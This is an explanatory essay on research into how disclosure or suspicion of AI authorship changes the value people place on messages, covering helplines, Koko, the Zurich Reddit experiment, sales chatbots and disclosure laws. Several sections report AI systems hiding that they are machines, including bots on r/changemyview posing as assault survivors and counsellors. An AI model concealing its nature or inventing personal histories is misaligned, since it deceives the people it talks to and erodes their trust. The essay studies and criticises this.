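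In 84% of these conversations, the counsellor reassured the client. Of those 975 clients, 55% became less suspicious and another 28% let the subject drop. In the other 182 conversations, the counsellor steered back to the client's problem without answering. Of those clients, 48% moved on and 52% asked again, became frustrated or left. Answering honestly seems better, but counsellors weren't randomly assigned to do so, and those who avoided the question may already have been writing the evasive replies that made the client suspicious.

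The figures have other weaknesses. Some clients may have been reacting to the automated messages that open many of the chats, although the helpline marks them as automated. A counsellor may occasionally have broken the helpline's rules by secretly using AI. The analysis also counts only suspicions that clients expressed, so it misses anyone who had doubts but kept quiet or stopped replying.

The rise in suspicion is consistent with Zhu and Molnar's finding that people assume a human author by default, because most people can keep making that assumption while a growing minority starts to question it. If 2.6% of their participants had been certain, without any prompting, that a chatbot wrote Alex's email, the average rating would have fallen by only about 0.03, far too little for the experiment to detect.

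### AI on a dating app

Doubt about who wrote a message matters a great deal in dating, where people use messages to decide whether they like and trust someone. In Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, participants read a dating profile but didn't talk to its writer. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested longer exchanges.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) is a study of romance scams, in which a swindler builds a relationship by text before asking for something. For seven days, participants exchanged messages with two partners, a person and a language model instructed never to reveal that it was an AI. Both used the same approach to win trust. At the end, participants trusted the language model considerably more than the person.

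The researchers then revealed that one of the two partners was an AI and asked which. Of 22 participants, 20 chose correctly. A group of 22 people guessing at random would do this well about once in 16,500 tries, so the week's messages must have contained clues. The participants either hadn't noticed them or hadn't let them affect their trust until somebody raised the question. They also had a much easier task than someone on a dating app, because they knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI.

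The result suggests that a small prompt can matter more than a week of evidence. But the study measured trust before the reveal, when participants still had little reason to wonder whether either partner was an AI. It would have been useful to measure trust again once they knew that one partner was an AI but not which, because their trust in the human partner might have fallen too.

### Who pays for the doubt

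In Zhu and Molnar's figures, a sender gets a rating of 0.13 when the recipient thinks the message could have come from either a person or a chatbot. With a truthful label, a sender who wrote every word would have got 0.39, and one who used a chatbot would have got −0.94. The recipient's uncertainty therefore lowers the first sender's rating by 0.26 and raises the second's by 1.07. If one message in five is AI-written, four honest writers together lose about as much as the one chatbot user gains.

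When the recipient doesn't think about AI, people who wrote their own message lose nothing, and people who used a chatbot are rated 1.37 higher than if they had admitted it. Molnar told Dolan that this puts people who can't or won't use AI at a disadvantage, because others can seem more articulate without being penalised. People who use AI and say so get the lowest ratings, so they have a good reason not to mention it, and recipients therefore have a reason to doubt anyone who doesn't.

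Recipients also lose something when they doubt that a sincere message came from a person. Someone who half suspects that a chatbot wrote a heartfelt apology may feel less comforted or be slower to forgive, even though the sender meant it. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic. If the suspicion caused this and was false, some of the writer's effort was wasted and the recipient missed some of the comfort it offered.

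Doubt may also protect people who write something unkind. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes an experiment in which people partly blamed the AI when a conversation with AI-assisted messages went badly. A reader who isn't sure that a friend wrote a cold reply has a reason not to take it personally. The model also predicts this if the same words seem less hurtful from an AI than from a friend.

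Honest writers can't easily defend themselves against suspicion, because a person who used a chatbot can also type "I wrote this myself." Molnar recommends phoning, leaving a voicemail or speaking in person. That may work between friends, but a counsellor on a text helpline can only offer more text. The reassurance that satisfied many of the helpline's clients was true, but a dishonest service could program a bot to send the same words.

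### The missing experiment

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have told people in a live conversation that their partner could be a human or an AI, then compared how heard or close they felt with people whose partner was clearly labeled as one or the other. Dolan lists live conversation among the questions Zhu and Molnar's work leaves open. Participants in that work read a single message from an imaginary sender, Alex, and did not need comfort from the sender.

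None of the live studies shows how doubt during a conversation affects what people get from it. Hohenstein's participants learned only after the chat that their partner might have used smart replies, and both partners were human. Turing-test interrogators are in doubt throughout, but nobody asks them how much the conversation helped. Yan and colleagues let people answer "not sure", and they did so for about 16% of their AI teammates and 17% of their human ones. But this question also came after the chat, and the researchers reported trust by who the teammates were and how they behaved, not by how sure the participants felt. The helpline conversations involved real doubt and mattered to people, but there are no ratings of how they felt afterwards.

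Doubt could do more harm in a live chat than in an email. Someone wondering whether their partner is a bot may test the partner instead of confiding, and will then get replies to the test. The conversation could become worse than one with a partner openly labelled as AI, where there is nothing to test. But a live partner can also answer questions, and a few attentive replies might settle the matter or make it seem unimportant. The simple model leaves out both possibilities because, in it, doubt changes only how the recipient values the words, not what either partner writes.

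To test the model, researchers could randomly assign people to be told that their chat partner is a human, that it is an AI, that it could be either, or nothing at all. Each of these four groups would need some human partners and some AI partners. Researchers would also need to ask the "either" group how likely they thought it was that their partner was human, which Zhu and Molnar didn't do for Alex's email. Asking only after people had given their ratings would keep the question from adding to their doubt, but the conversation might have changed their answer by then.

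The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the AI label lowers ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation, as in several of the comfort studies, and people who are unsure think their partner is equally likely to be a bot or a person. The model then predicts that their ratings will be an eighth of a standard deviation lower than those of people given the human label. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group, compared with about 80 in the Freiburg experiment on closeness.

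## Undisclosed AI in support services, forums and sales

Companies and researchers have let AI write or talk to thousands of people who hadn't signed up for an experiment. None of them ran the four-group test that Zhu and Molnar's model needs, and some kept poor records of what the recipients believed. But the recipients wanted something real, such as comfort, a good argument or a load for their truck, and some later learned that AI had been involved.

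### Koko's co-written replies

Koko is a non-profit service where people describe a problem and other users write back. In October 2022, it began offering the users who replied a draft by OpenAI's GPT-3, which they could edit, send or reject. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the results three months later in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. The test covered about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated messages written with AI significantly higher than those people wrote alone (p < 0.001), and response times fell by half, to well under a minute.

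Koko still withdrew the feature quickly. Morris wrote that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". He thought a machine's sympathy feels empty because the machine has no experience of hardship and makes no effort. He compared it to an e-card with the same words as a card someone went out and bought.

Many readers took "people" to mean the 4,000 recipients, who had apparently liked the messages until they learned that a chatbot had helped write them. *Discord's Kokobot triggers an ethics controversy* reports it that way and adds that users stopped rating the messages highly. In Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*, recipients do not seem to have been warned that a chatbot might have written part of their support.

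Morris then gave a different account in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. He said that "people" meant himself and his team, and that they had ended the test after a few days because the replies "felt kind of sterile". He also said that Koko told users about the bot when they joined, and that each AI-assisted message came with a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023) also states that recipients saw the note every time.

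The accounts are partly compatible, because messages could have carried a note even if recipients were neither warned in advance nor asked to consent to an experiment. Recipients who saw the name "Koko Bot" might also not have realized that a language model had written the sympathetic sentence they were reading. The helpers certainly knew, since they chose whether to use the draft. The evidence for what the recipients knew is the word of Morris and his company.

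If the later account is right, recipients saw the note and still rated the messages higher, so Koko is not an example of a benefit that disappeared on disclosure. Participants in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study similarly still preferred AI replies after learning who had written them. The line about people learning the truth would then describe how the staff felt.

Even the higher ratings are weak evidence. Helpers accepted the draft about half the time, according to *Discord's Kokobot triggers an ethics controversy*, and they may have used it for easier problems. Recipients may also have rated the AI-assisted replies higher because they came faster. Morris gave a p-value but not the size of the difference. If recipients had rated all 30,000 messages, half of them AI-assisted, a gap of 0.04 standard deviations, too small for any recipient to notice, would have produced p < 0.001. Morris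 had no official data to share when NBC News asked, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023).

### AI comments on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post opinions for others to challenge and award a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI comments there without telling anyone. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, describes their method. Software randomly assigned each new post to one of three treatments. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In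 the third, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies. The models drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts then posted the winner, usually after about a quarter of an hour. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | Margin of error (95%) |
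|---|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

Profiling the posters, which later caused much of the anger, made almost no difference to the result.

The sixfold lead over humans is probably exaggerated. The 3% counts every direct reply that a human member wrote, including careless ones. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered, because those posts no longer existed. The AI earned an estimated 70 deltas on the remaining 478, so if none of the deleted posts had produced one, its overall rate would have been 6.6%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives larger totals, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. Both rates are still well above 3%. A comparison with individual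 members is more informative. The AI with profiles had a higher success rate than about 99% of regular commenters, and than 98% of those who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* criticises the study for not controlling for trolls or other bots, which means some of the posters who awarded deltas might not have been people either. The study also had no comments that were openly from an AI, so it can't show whether members would have awarded fewer deltas if they had known an AI wrote the comments.

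The researchers write that members never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments. This is weaker evidence that the bots were undetectable than it seems, because the forum's Rule 3 restricts accusations against other members. A member with suspicions during the experiment may have kept quiet or told a moderator. The moderators later had to explain that the rule didn't stop anyone from discussing the fake accounts in the comments on their announcement. By then, Reddit had also removed about 20 of the team's 34 accounts for breaking its terms of service, though it isn't known whether Reddit had recognised them as bots.

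### Invented lives

The moderators announced the experiment on 26 April 2025 in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The characters they listed included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One comment described in the first person how a 22-year-old woman had targeted the narrator when he was 15.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 657 of them (43%), the AI claimed a social or professional identity or a personal history, and in 65% it appealed to direct experience. Such claims work as evidence on a debating forum, but members can't check them as they could check an argument about the law, and can only decide whether to trust the commenter.

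The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers didn't follow it. The moderators also say that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

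The moderators filed a complaint and asked for a public apology and for the university to advise against publication. The ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be out of proportion to their importance. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but maintained that the subject justified it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced the demands. The team decided not to publish.

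KUNC's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025) explains that members felt they had been unwitting research subjects, since nobody had asked them to take part. They also felt that AI had tainted a forum they took seriously. The moderators called it "a decidedly human space", where people don't come to discuss their views with AI. A survey or a hidden camera could also have caused the first complaint, but the second was specifically about arguing with AI instead of a person.

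In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum's members will now trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. One reader commented that they are willing to change their mind online only because they sense a person on the other side, and that widespread AI would make them impossible to persuade. Another thought it made no difference whether a person or a bot wrote the posts, because the words had the effect and everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym. These readers may not have been members of the forum, and nobody measured whether its members became less trusting.

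Undisclosed bots are still used on forums. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes automated Reddit accounts that gave awards to users. Some accounts had profiles that identified them as bots, while others posed as human fans. The researchers did not get the recipients' consent. They thought it impractical to message recipients privately afterwards, and planned to explain the experiment in a public post when the study was published.

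### Sales calls

The Zurich team had no openly labelled bots, but an experiment at a financial services company did. *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 6,200 customers received a tightly scripted sales call from either a worker or a voice chatbot, chosen at random. When the chatbot didn't identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

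These figures mean that for every 100 sales the undisclosed chatbot made, the disclosed one made about 20 and an inexperienced worker about 25. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and had shorter calls. They also thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent as the undisclosed one. Disclosure reduced sales less if the chatbot identified itself later or if the customer had used AI before.

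A fall of 80% is much larger than the label effects on comforting messages, but the settings have little in common. People who get an unwanted sales call want a reason to end it, and learning that the caller is a robot gives them one. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found a much smaller loss when the call was about work. A Chinese freight platform had a voice chatbot contact 11,000 truck drivers, and drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when it disclosed that it was a chatbot. Adding interjections and filler words made drivers more likely to respond and talk for longer, and reduced the harm from disclosure, so a company can gain from making a chatbot sound human even when it discloses that the caller is a machine.

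Other results limit the conclusions we can draw from Luo and colleagues' sales figures. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that AI callers were much less effective than people at getting borrowers who had missed payments to repay. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less, perhaps because a promise to a machine feels less binding. A chatbot that matches good salespeople on a short script may fail at a task that depends on a sense of obligation. Disclosure doesn't always hurt, either. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* found that revealing ChatGPT's part in writing adverts had a positive effect on consumers, though people who read an advert don't have a conversation with the program that wrote it.

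### A cooperation game

The second well-known experiment of 2019 involved no conversation, which makes it easier to see how being told the partner is a bot or a person affects behaviour. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. The partner was either a person or a bot, and half the players were told the wrong one.

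People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. The bot rewarded cooperation, tentatively forgave lapses and punished repeated refusals, which kept its partners cooperating, while cooperation between two people declined over the game. But players who believed they were playing with a bot cooperated less, by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bot's advantage. An openly identified bot received less cooperation than an openly identified human at first and caught up only late in the game, when cooperation between human pairs had declined.

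The players didn't start out markedly hostile, as the label made no significant difference in the first round. It did from the second round on, even when the partner had just cooperated. The difference persisted through fifty rounds of fair treatment. It also persisted among another 190 players who were told that people tend to do better if they treat the bot as a human.

The label also affected how the bot played. Its program keeps an estimate of how much it will earn, and when partners refused to cooperate, it lowered that estimate and became less likely to work towards mutual cooperation. A player's distrust could therefore make the bot less cooperative, and the same could happen in a live chat with a suspected bot.

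Players may be less wary of bots now. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played the same kind of game with GPT-5.2 and could exchange messages with it, and cooperation was high. However, the human comparison data came from an earlier study, and the experiment had no group that was told the AI was a person, so it can't show whether labeling the AI as a bot still lowers cooperation by ten points.

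### Who gains when the bot says nothing

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and efficiency, in which a machine gets better results if it conceals that it is a machine. Who benefits from those results varies from case to case.

In the game, both sides benefit. Players who cooperated more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.58 when the partner was a bot, so people who distrusted an honest bot mostly hurt themselves. In the sales experiment, the company clearly gains from concealment, but a purchase isn't always good for the customer. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) quotes Luo's argument that customers gain too, because companies save on labour and can charge less, but that depends on the company passing the savings on. Some customers who declined when they knew they were talking to a bot may have been right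 to decline, yet the experiment counts them all as losses.

On r/changemyview, the researchers got their data, and some posters presumably got a better argument than a human would have given them. Some of the harm fell on people who had no contact with the bots. If members become suspicious, they will be more likely to disbelieve a real survivor who posts about an assault, as happens to honest senders in Zhu and Molnar's figures.

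Neither of the 2019 experiments measured such harm. Luo and colleagues counted purchases, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues counted choices in one game. A company that hides its bots for years may lose customers when the news gets out, and the 79.7% figure doesn't measure that loss. The figure may also overstate the long-term loss for a company that discloses its bots, since customers might get used to them. In Luo and colleagues' study, disclosure reduced purchases less among people with experience of AI, which hints at this.

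A bot can't ask someone for permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to agree in advance on a general policy about when machines may conceal their nature. They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, where everyone accepts not knowing who is playing because it leads to a better choice. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt replied in Nature Middle East (2019) that people should have a right to know by default, at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Talking to another person can have benefits that are hard to quantify, and a developer who optimises for speed or savings may ignore them.

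### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly chosen to require disclosure. As of December 2026, California has two laws on the subject in force. SB 1001, passed in 2018, covers bots that sell or campaign, and SB 243, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. In the European Union, Article 50(1) of the AI Act applies to chatbots in general.

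| Law | What triggers disclosure | Main exceptions | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, bots | Using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity and deceive them about the message's content, in order to sell something or influence a vote | None needed beyond these conditions; a clear disclosure removes liability | July 2019 |
| California, companion chatbots | A reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, or the operator knows the user is a minor | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service; some video-game characters and voice assistants | January 2026 |
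| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | A provider supplies an AI system meant to interact directly with people | Cases where the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person; some systems for detecting or investigating crime | August 2026 |

California's older law is much narrower than its popular name, the bot law, suggests. It requires proof of an intent to deceive and of a commercial or electoral purpose. The Zurich comments had neither purpose. The law covers bots on websites and apps, so it would not apply to the sales calls in Luo and colleagues' experiment, which were made by telephone. It also defines a bot as an account on which a person does almost none of the activity, so it would not cover a Koko helper who approved each message.

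The European rule applies to speech as well as text, whether or not there is any bad intention. The notice must come no later than the person's first interaction with the system, which rules out the late disclosure that worked best for the company Luo and colleagues studied. The exception for obvious cases should be narrow for a bot with a persona prompt, given how often attentive interrogators in San Diego took one for a person. A website with a robot icon and the words "virtual assistant" is more likely to qualify.

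Much of what this section describes would probably still fall outside the European rule. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, although it isn't clear that an experiment built on commercial models would qualify. The duty to disclose applies when people interact directly with an AI system, and Koko's recipients were dealing with a human helper who had used one. Another part of Article 50 covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. None of the three laws requires a friend to admit that a chatbot wrote their thank-you note, so the laws do little about the doubts that Zhu and Molnar studied.

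### Repeated reminders

One notice at the start may not be enough for someone who talks to a companion chatbot for hours every day. California's companion law requires operators to remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours of continuing use. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reminders every three hours for adults too.

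There is little evidence on whether disclosure helps. The most relevant experiment is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which recruited 2,800 people through Prolific. Participants who had been in a personal dispute discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label above the chat, a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", a third saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic (that it tells users what they want to hear), and a fourth saw that warning with a description of the harm this can do. The warnings changed how people perceived the chatbot, but not how much it influenced their belief that they were in the right or their desire to make amends.

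If an explicit warning about flattery doesn't weaken its effect, a statement that the chatbot isn't human is unlikely to, especially since most participants probably knew that already. But the label was a banner shown throughout one short conversation, while the laws require an interruption after hours of use, which is harder to overlook. The participants also weren't in a relationship with the chatbot, so the experiment provides little evidence about the users legislators had in mind.

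In a 2026 article, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders might harm those users. People who confide in a companion chatbot generally know what it is, they say, and some confide in it for that reason. A reminder then adds no information, but it may distress a lonely person by pointing out that the one they feel close to isn't there. The researchers based their argument on related studies and did not test reminders themselves.

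In the Freiburg study, people felt less close to a chat partner labeled as AI. This gives some support to the concern that reminders can do harm, because a reminder at a bad moment might have the same effect on someone who depends on feeling close to a chatbot. But users who chose a chatbot to avoid being judged, as many did in Shi and colleagues' studies, might not mind being reminded. None of these studies tested people who had used a chatbot for months.

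Reminders that a chatbot is an AI are most justified for people who don't know or who lose track. A child may not clearly distinguish a character that remembers their birthday from a friend who does, and an adult in a mental health crisis may come to believe that a chatbot is conscious or trapped. A single notice from weeks earlier won't help them much. It's uncertain whether repeated notices would, because someone with a fixed belief can dismiss them as the company's doing.

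A trial could settle part of this by randomly assigning users of a companion app to get either one notice at the start or a reminder every three hours, then comparing their loneliness, hours of use and contact with other people over several months. It would need to report results for isolated users separately, since an average could hide serious harm to a few people if most benefited. It would also have to recruit heavy users, because someone who chats for half an hour would never see the three-hour reminder.

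## Why the partner's nature changes what the exchange is worth

People usually value the same words less when they think a program wrote them, but some people would rather confide in a program than in a stranger. A good explanation has to fit both results. Researchers disagree about what a conversation loses when the partner is a machine, so their explanations predict the largest losses in different situations.

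### Effort

Writing a thoughtful reply takes time that the writer could have spent on something else. Signalling theory, from economics, holds that a signal is more believable the more the sender gives up to send it. Zhu and Molnar give the example of an apology. A handwritten note takes longer than a text message and is harder to fake, so it is better evidence of remorse. Anyone can get a moving apology from a chatbot in seconds, which makes it poor evidence.

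Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, applied this idea to comfort. Human empathy is limited and takes effort, so giving it to someone shows that they matter. A program can offer the same sympathy to everyone without effort. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that empathy helps the recipient predict how the other person will act later. A friend who stays up to answer a message tonight will probably answer the next one too.

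If effort is what counts, the AI label should lower ratings most when a person was expected to make an effort and didn't. It did lower ratings of Alex, who had a chatbot write a personal email, far more than ratings of comforting replies from strangers. Zhu and Molnar also describe an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people were less willing to forgive someone who had used AI to write an apology. They minded less if the AI had only translated it or corrected the grammar, perhaps because the sender had still worked out what to say. The experiment on medical advice fits this explanation less well, because readers gave almost no credit for the human's part in advice written with AI help.

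Participants in the studies by Wenger and colleagues preferred to hear from a human even though they thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, which seems to contradict the effort explanation. But that explanation is about what the writer gave up to produce the text, while the question about effort probably measured how much work the text appeared to have taken. A long, careful reply from ChatGPT can look like hard work even though no one gave up time to write it.

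The link these studies found between perceived effort and feeling heard is also ambiguous, because a good reply may make people feel heard and look like hard work without the perceived effort having any influence. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, describes experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made, and concludes that perceived human effort strongly predicts trust and support. A further test would give all recipients the same reply, but tell some that the writer had spent twenty minutes on it and others that the writer had spent twenty seconds.

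### Shared feeling

Perry also argues that comfort depends on people's sense that somebody shares their pain or joy, and that they lose this sense once they know an AI wrote the words. If so, the AI label should do little harm to a reply that only shows understanding, and more harm to one in which the AI claims to feel something.

Rubin and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern. The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026) reports from a talk by Perry that people valued replies showing understanding about equally under both labels, and that the caring replies used phrases such as "I'm here for you".

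That phrase is a promise, not a claim about what the writer feels, and readers may discount it from a program because a program can't visit. This fits the idea of empathy as a sign of future commitment at least as well as it fits the idea of empathy as shared feeling. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, however, the AI label made the writer seem to share the friend's emotions less but had no significant effect on how much the writer seemed to want to help. Those readers were judging advice meant for someone else, so they weren't being promised anything themselves.

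The explanation works only if people believe that AI can't feel. Psychologists often measure beliefs about minds along two dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel things such as fear. These dimensions come from a survey by Gray and colleagues about 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) concludes from later research that people credit AI with some mind, but with less experience than agency. This matches the effect of the label, since summing up a problem correctly takes something like agency, which people are fairly willing to grant a chatbot, while grieving with someone takes experience.

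What people believe about an AI can also change how they receive its words, so the penalty for being an AI is not fixed. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, cite an experiment that led people to believe an AI had caring motives, manipulative ones or none. Those who believed it cared found it more empathetic, and the effect was stronger with a more sophisticated AI. But how people receive an AI's words may also shape what they believe about it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that people may attribute minds to others partly because they want to connect with them. A lonely user might come to believe in a chatbot's feelings because its messages are comforting.

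Labelling a chatbot as an AI also doesn't settle whether it can think or feel. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, interviewed 25 people in close relationships with chatbots, most of them romantic. The interviewees knew they were talking to an AI, but some were unsure whether it could think or feel. They coped with their doubts by looking for information, avoiding certain topics, adjusting their expectations or withdrawing. Avoiding the subject makes sense for people whose comfort depends on not knowing whether the chatbot has thoughts or feelings.

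Labeling replies as AI-written makes it hard to separate the effects of effort and shared feeling, because most people think a program offers neither. A better test would give everyone the same reply and attribute it to a person. Researchers could tell some readers that the writer had been through the same thing and answered in a moment, and tell others that the writer hadn't but had spent an hour on the reply.

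### Engagement

People may also get less out of a conversation with a partner they think is a machine because they put less into it. The clearest example is the prisoner's dilemma experiment, where a player's distrust could make the bot less cooperative in turn.

The label makes a difference even to people who only read a finished text, which it shouldn't if this were the main cause. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, participants described their problem before they saw any label, so the label couldn't have affected what they put in. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, people rated physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions from an online forum. They found an answer more empathic when they believed a physician had written it, regardless of who had, and gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's answers labelled as a physician's.

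In Zhou and colleagues' review, the gap in rapport and empathy was large for imagined exchanges and close to zero for real-time ones. If lower engagement explained the gap, it should be larger in real-time conversation, where each partner can respond to the other. Kleinert and colleagues found that people gave shorter answers under the AI label, but the shorter answers explain little of the gap in closeness. Lower engagement probably does harm in games and sales calls, but it can't explain why a finished message loses value.

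### Fear of judgement

People can also find it easier to confide in a machine. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, cites research in which people told virtual agents more than they told other people because they worried less about being judged. This would explain why many people in Shi and colleagues' experiments chose an AI, and why those who got one were more satisfied than those who got a person instead.

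In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a US technology company talked through a stressful situation with a chatbot that led them through eleven questions and gave no advice. Participants described it as a non-judgemental space, and their stress fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale, though the study had no comparison group. They were divided about the chatbot's expressions of empathy. In a conversation like this, users do most of the thinking themselves, as they did with ELIZA, so it may matter little whether the partner feels anything.

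If people value freedom from judgement, suspecting that a human is involved can also do harm. Someone who confides in a chatbot because nobody is listening loses some of that freedom when they suspect that a person is reading along, as in the story about Weizenbaum's secretary and the logs.

Zhu and Molnar's weighted average may understate this loss. Suppose someone would rate a conversation 6 out of 7 if only a program read their confession, and 3 if a person did. With a 10% chance that a person is secretly reading, the weighted average is 5.7. But a single reader is enough to expose a secret, so the user may leave out what they most needed to say.

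Hardly any clients of the Indian crisis helpline said they would prefer an AI. That is only weak evidence against this explanation, because people who would rather talk to a machine have little reason to contact human counsellors.

### Learning the truth later

Someone who felt better after a conversation may think less of it when they learn that a bot was answering. Part of this would be the usual drop in how people value a conversation when they are told their partner is a bot. Having been lied to might lower their opinion further, in which case people who find out afterwards should end up less satisfied than people who knew from the start.

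*Attitudes towards AI counseling* allows a rough check. All participants talked to the same counselling chatbot, but the researchers told one group that it was human. Before learning the truth, this group rated the quality of support at 7.12, compared with 6.34 among people who had known it was an AI, a gap of half a standard deviation. After learning the truth, the first group lowered its scores for the relationship from 7.53 to 7.00, for achieving their goals from 7.64 to 6.89, and for the chatbot's approach from 6.93 to 6.64.

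These three scores fell by about 0.5 on average, less than the overall gap of 0.78 between the groups. Participants seem to have kept some of the benefit of the false belief, and there is no sign that being lied to lowered their scores further. But people who have just given a score may not want to change it much. The ratings were also about the quality of the session, and someone can think a session went well and still feel cheated.

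Members of r/changemyview were angry about the deception itself, although the AI's comments had persuaded some posters. How much a conversation loses value when someone later learns that the other party was a bot may depend on what the bot said. An argument about tax can be sound whoever makes it, but a story about surviving an assault is worthless as evidence if nobody lived through it.

### Does anyone need to understand?

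Inzlicht and colleagues ask how AI's expressions of empathy affect the recipient, leaving aside whether AI can really empathise. People become absorbed in television characters they know are fictional, and may be able to feel cared for by a chatbot in much the same way. A chatbot doesn't tire, and in the researchers' own trials ChatGPT didn't favour particular groups the way people often do when they sympathise. The researchers argue that human welfare could improve if more people feel heard and cared for. They also warn that a chatbot might sympathise with someone's wish to exploit a partner, and that users might lose patience with the more limited sympathy of real people.

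Others think that being understood requires another mind, so a person can get the right words, feel understood, and still be mistaken. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2022), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that better technology can't fix this in healthcare, because a system without emotions can't engage emotionally with a patient. Turkle has long made a similar distinction, accepting that simulated thinking may count as thinking but denying that simulated feeling is feeling.

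Tagesson and Stenseke object that Perry makes the value of empathy depend on the recipient's attitude. They point out that a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doesn't think it's genuine. But this example also counts against Inzlicht and colleagues. If real care keeps its value when the recipient doubts it, part of that value doesn't depend on the recipient's feelings, and a program that only produces those feelings doesn't provide that part.

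Tagesson and Stenseke also expect attitudes to change, especially if people get programs that each treat their own user as more important than anyone else. Those users might well feel singled out. Perry could reply that a company can copy such a program at almost no cost, so a user who thought about the million others like it would learn little about their own importance.

In Yin and colleagues' study, the people who felt least heard had received a real person's reply labeled as AI. This counts against the view that only the partner's mind matters. Being understood seems to be worth most when somebody understands and the recipient knows it.

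### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick tests the idea that only feelings matter by imagining a machine that can give people any experiences they like. They float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and while inside, they believe everything is really happening. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they are. If so, more matters to them than how their lives feel from the inside.

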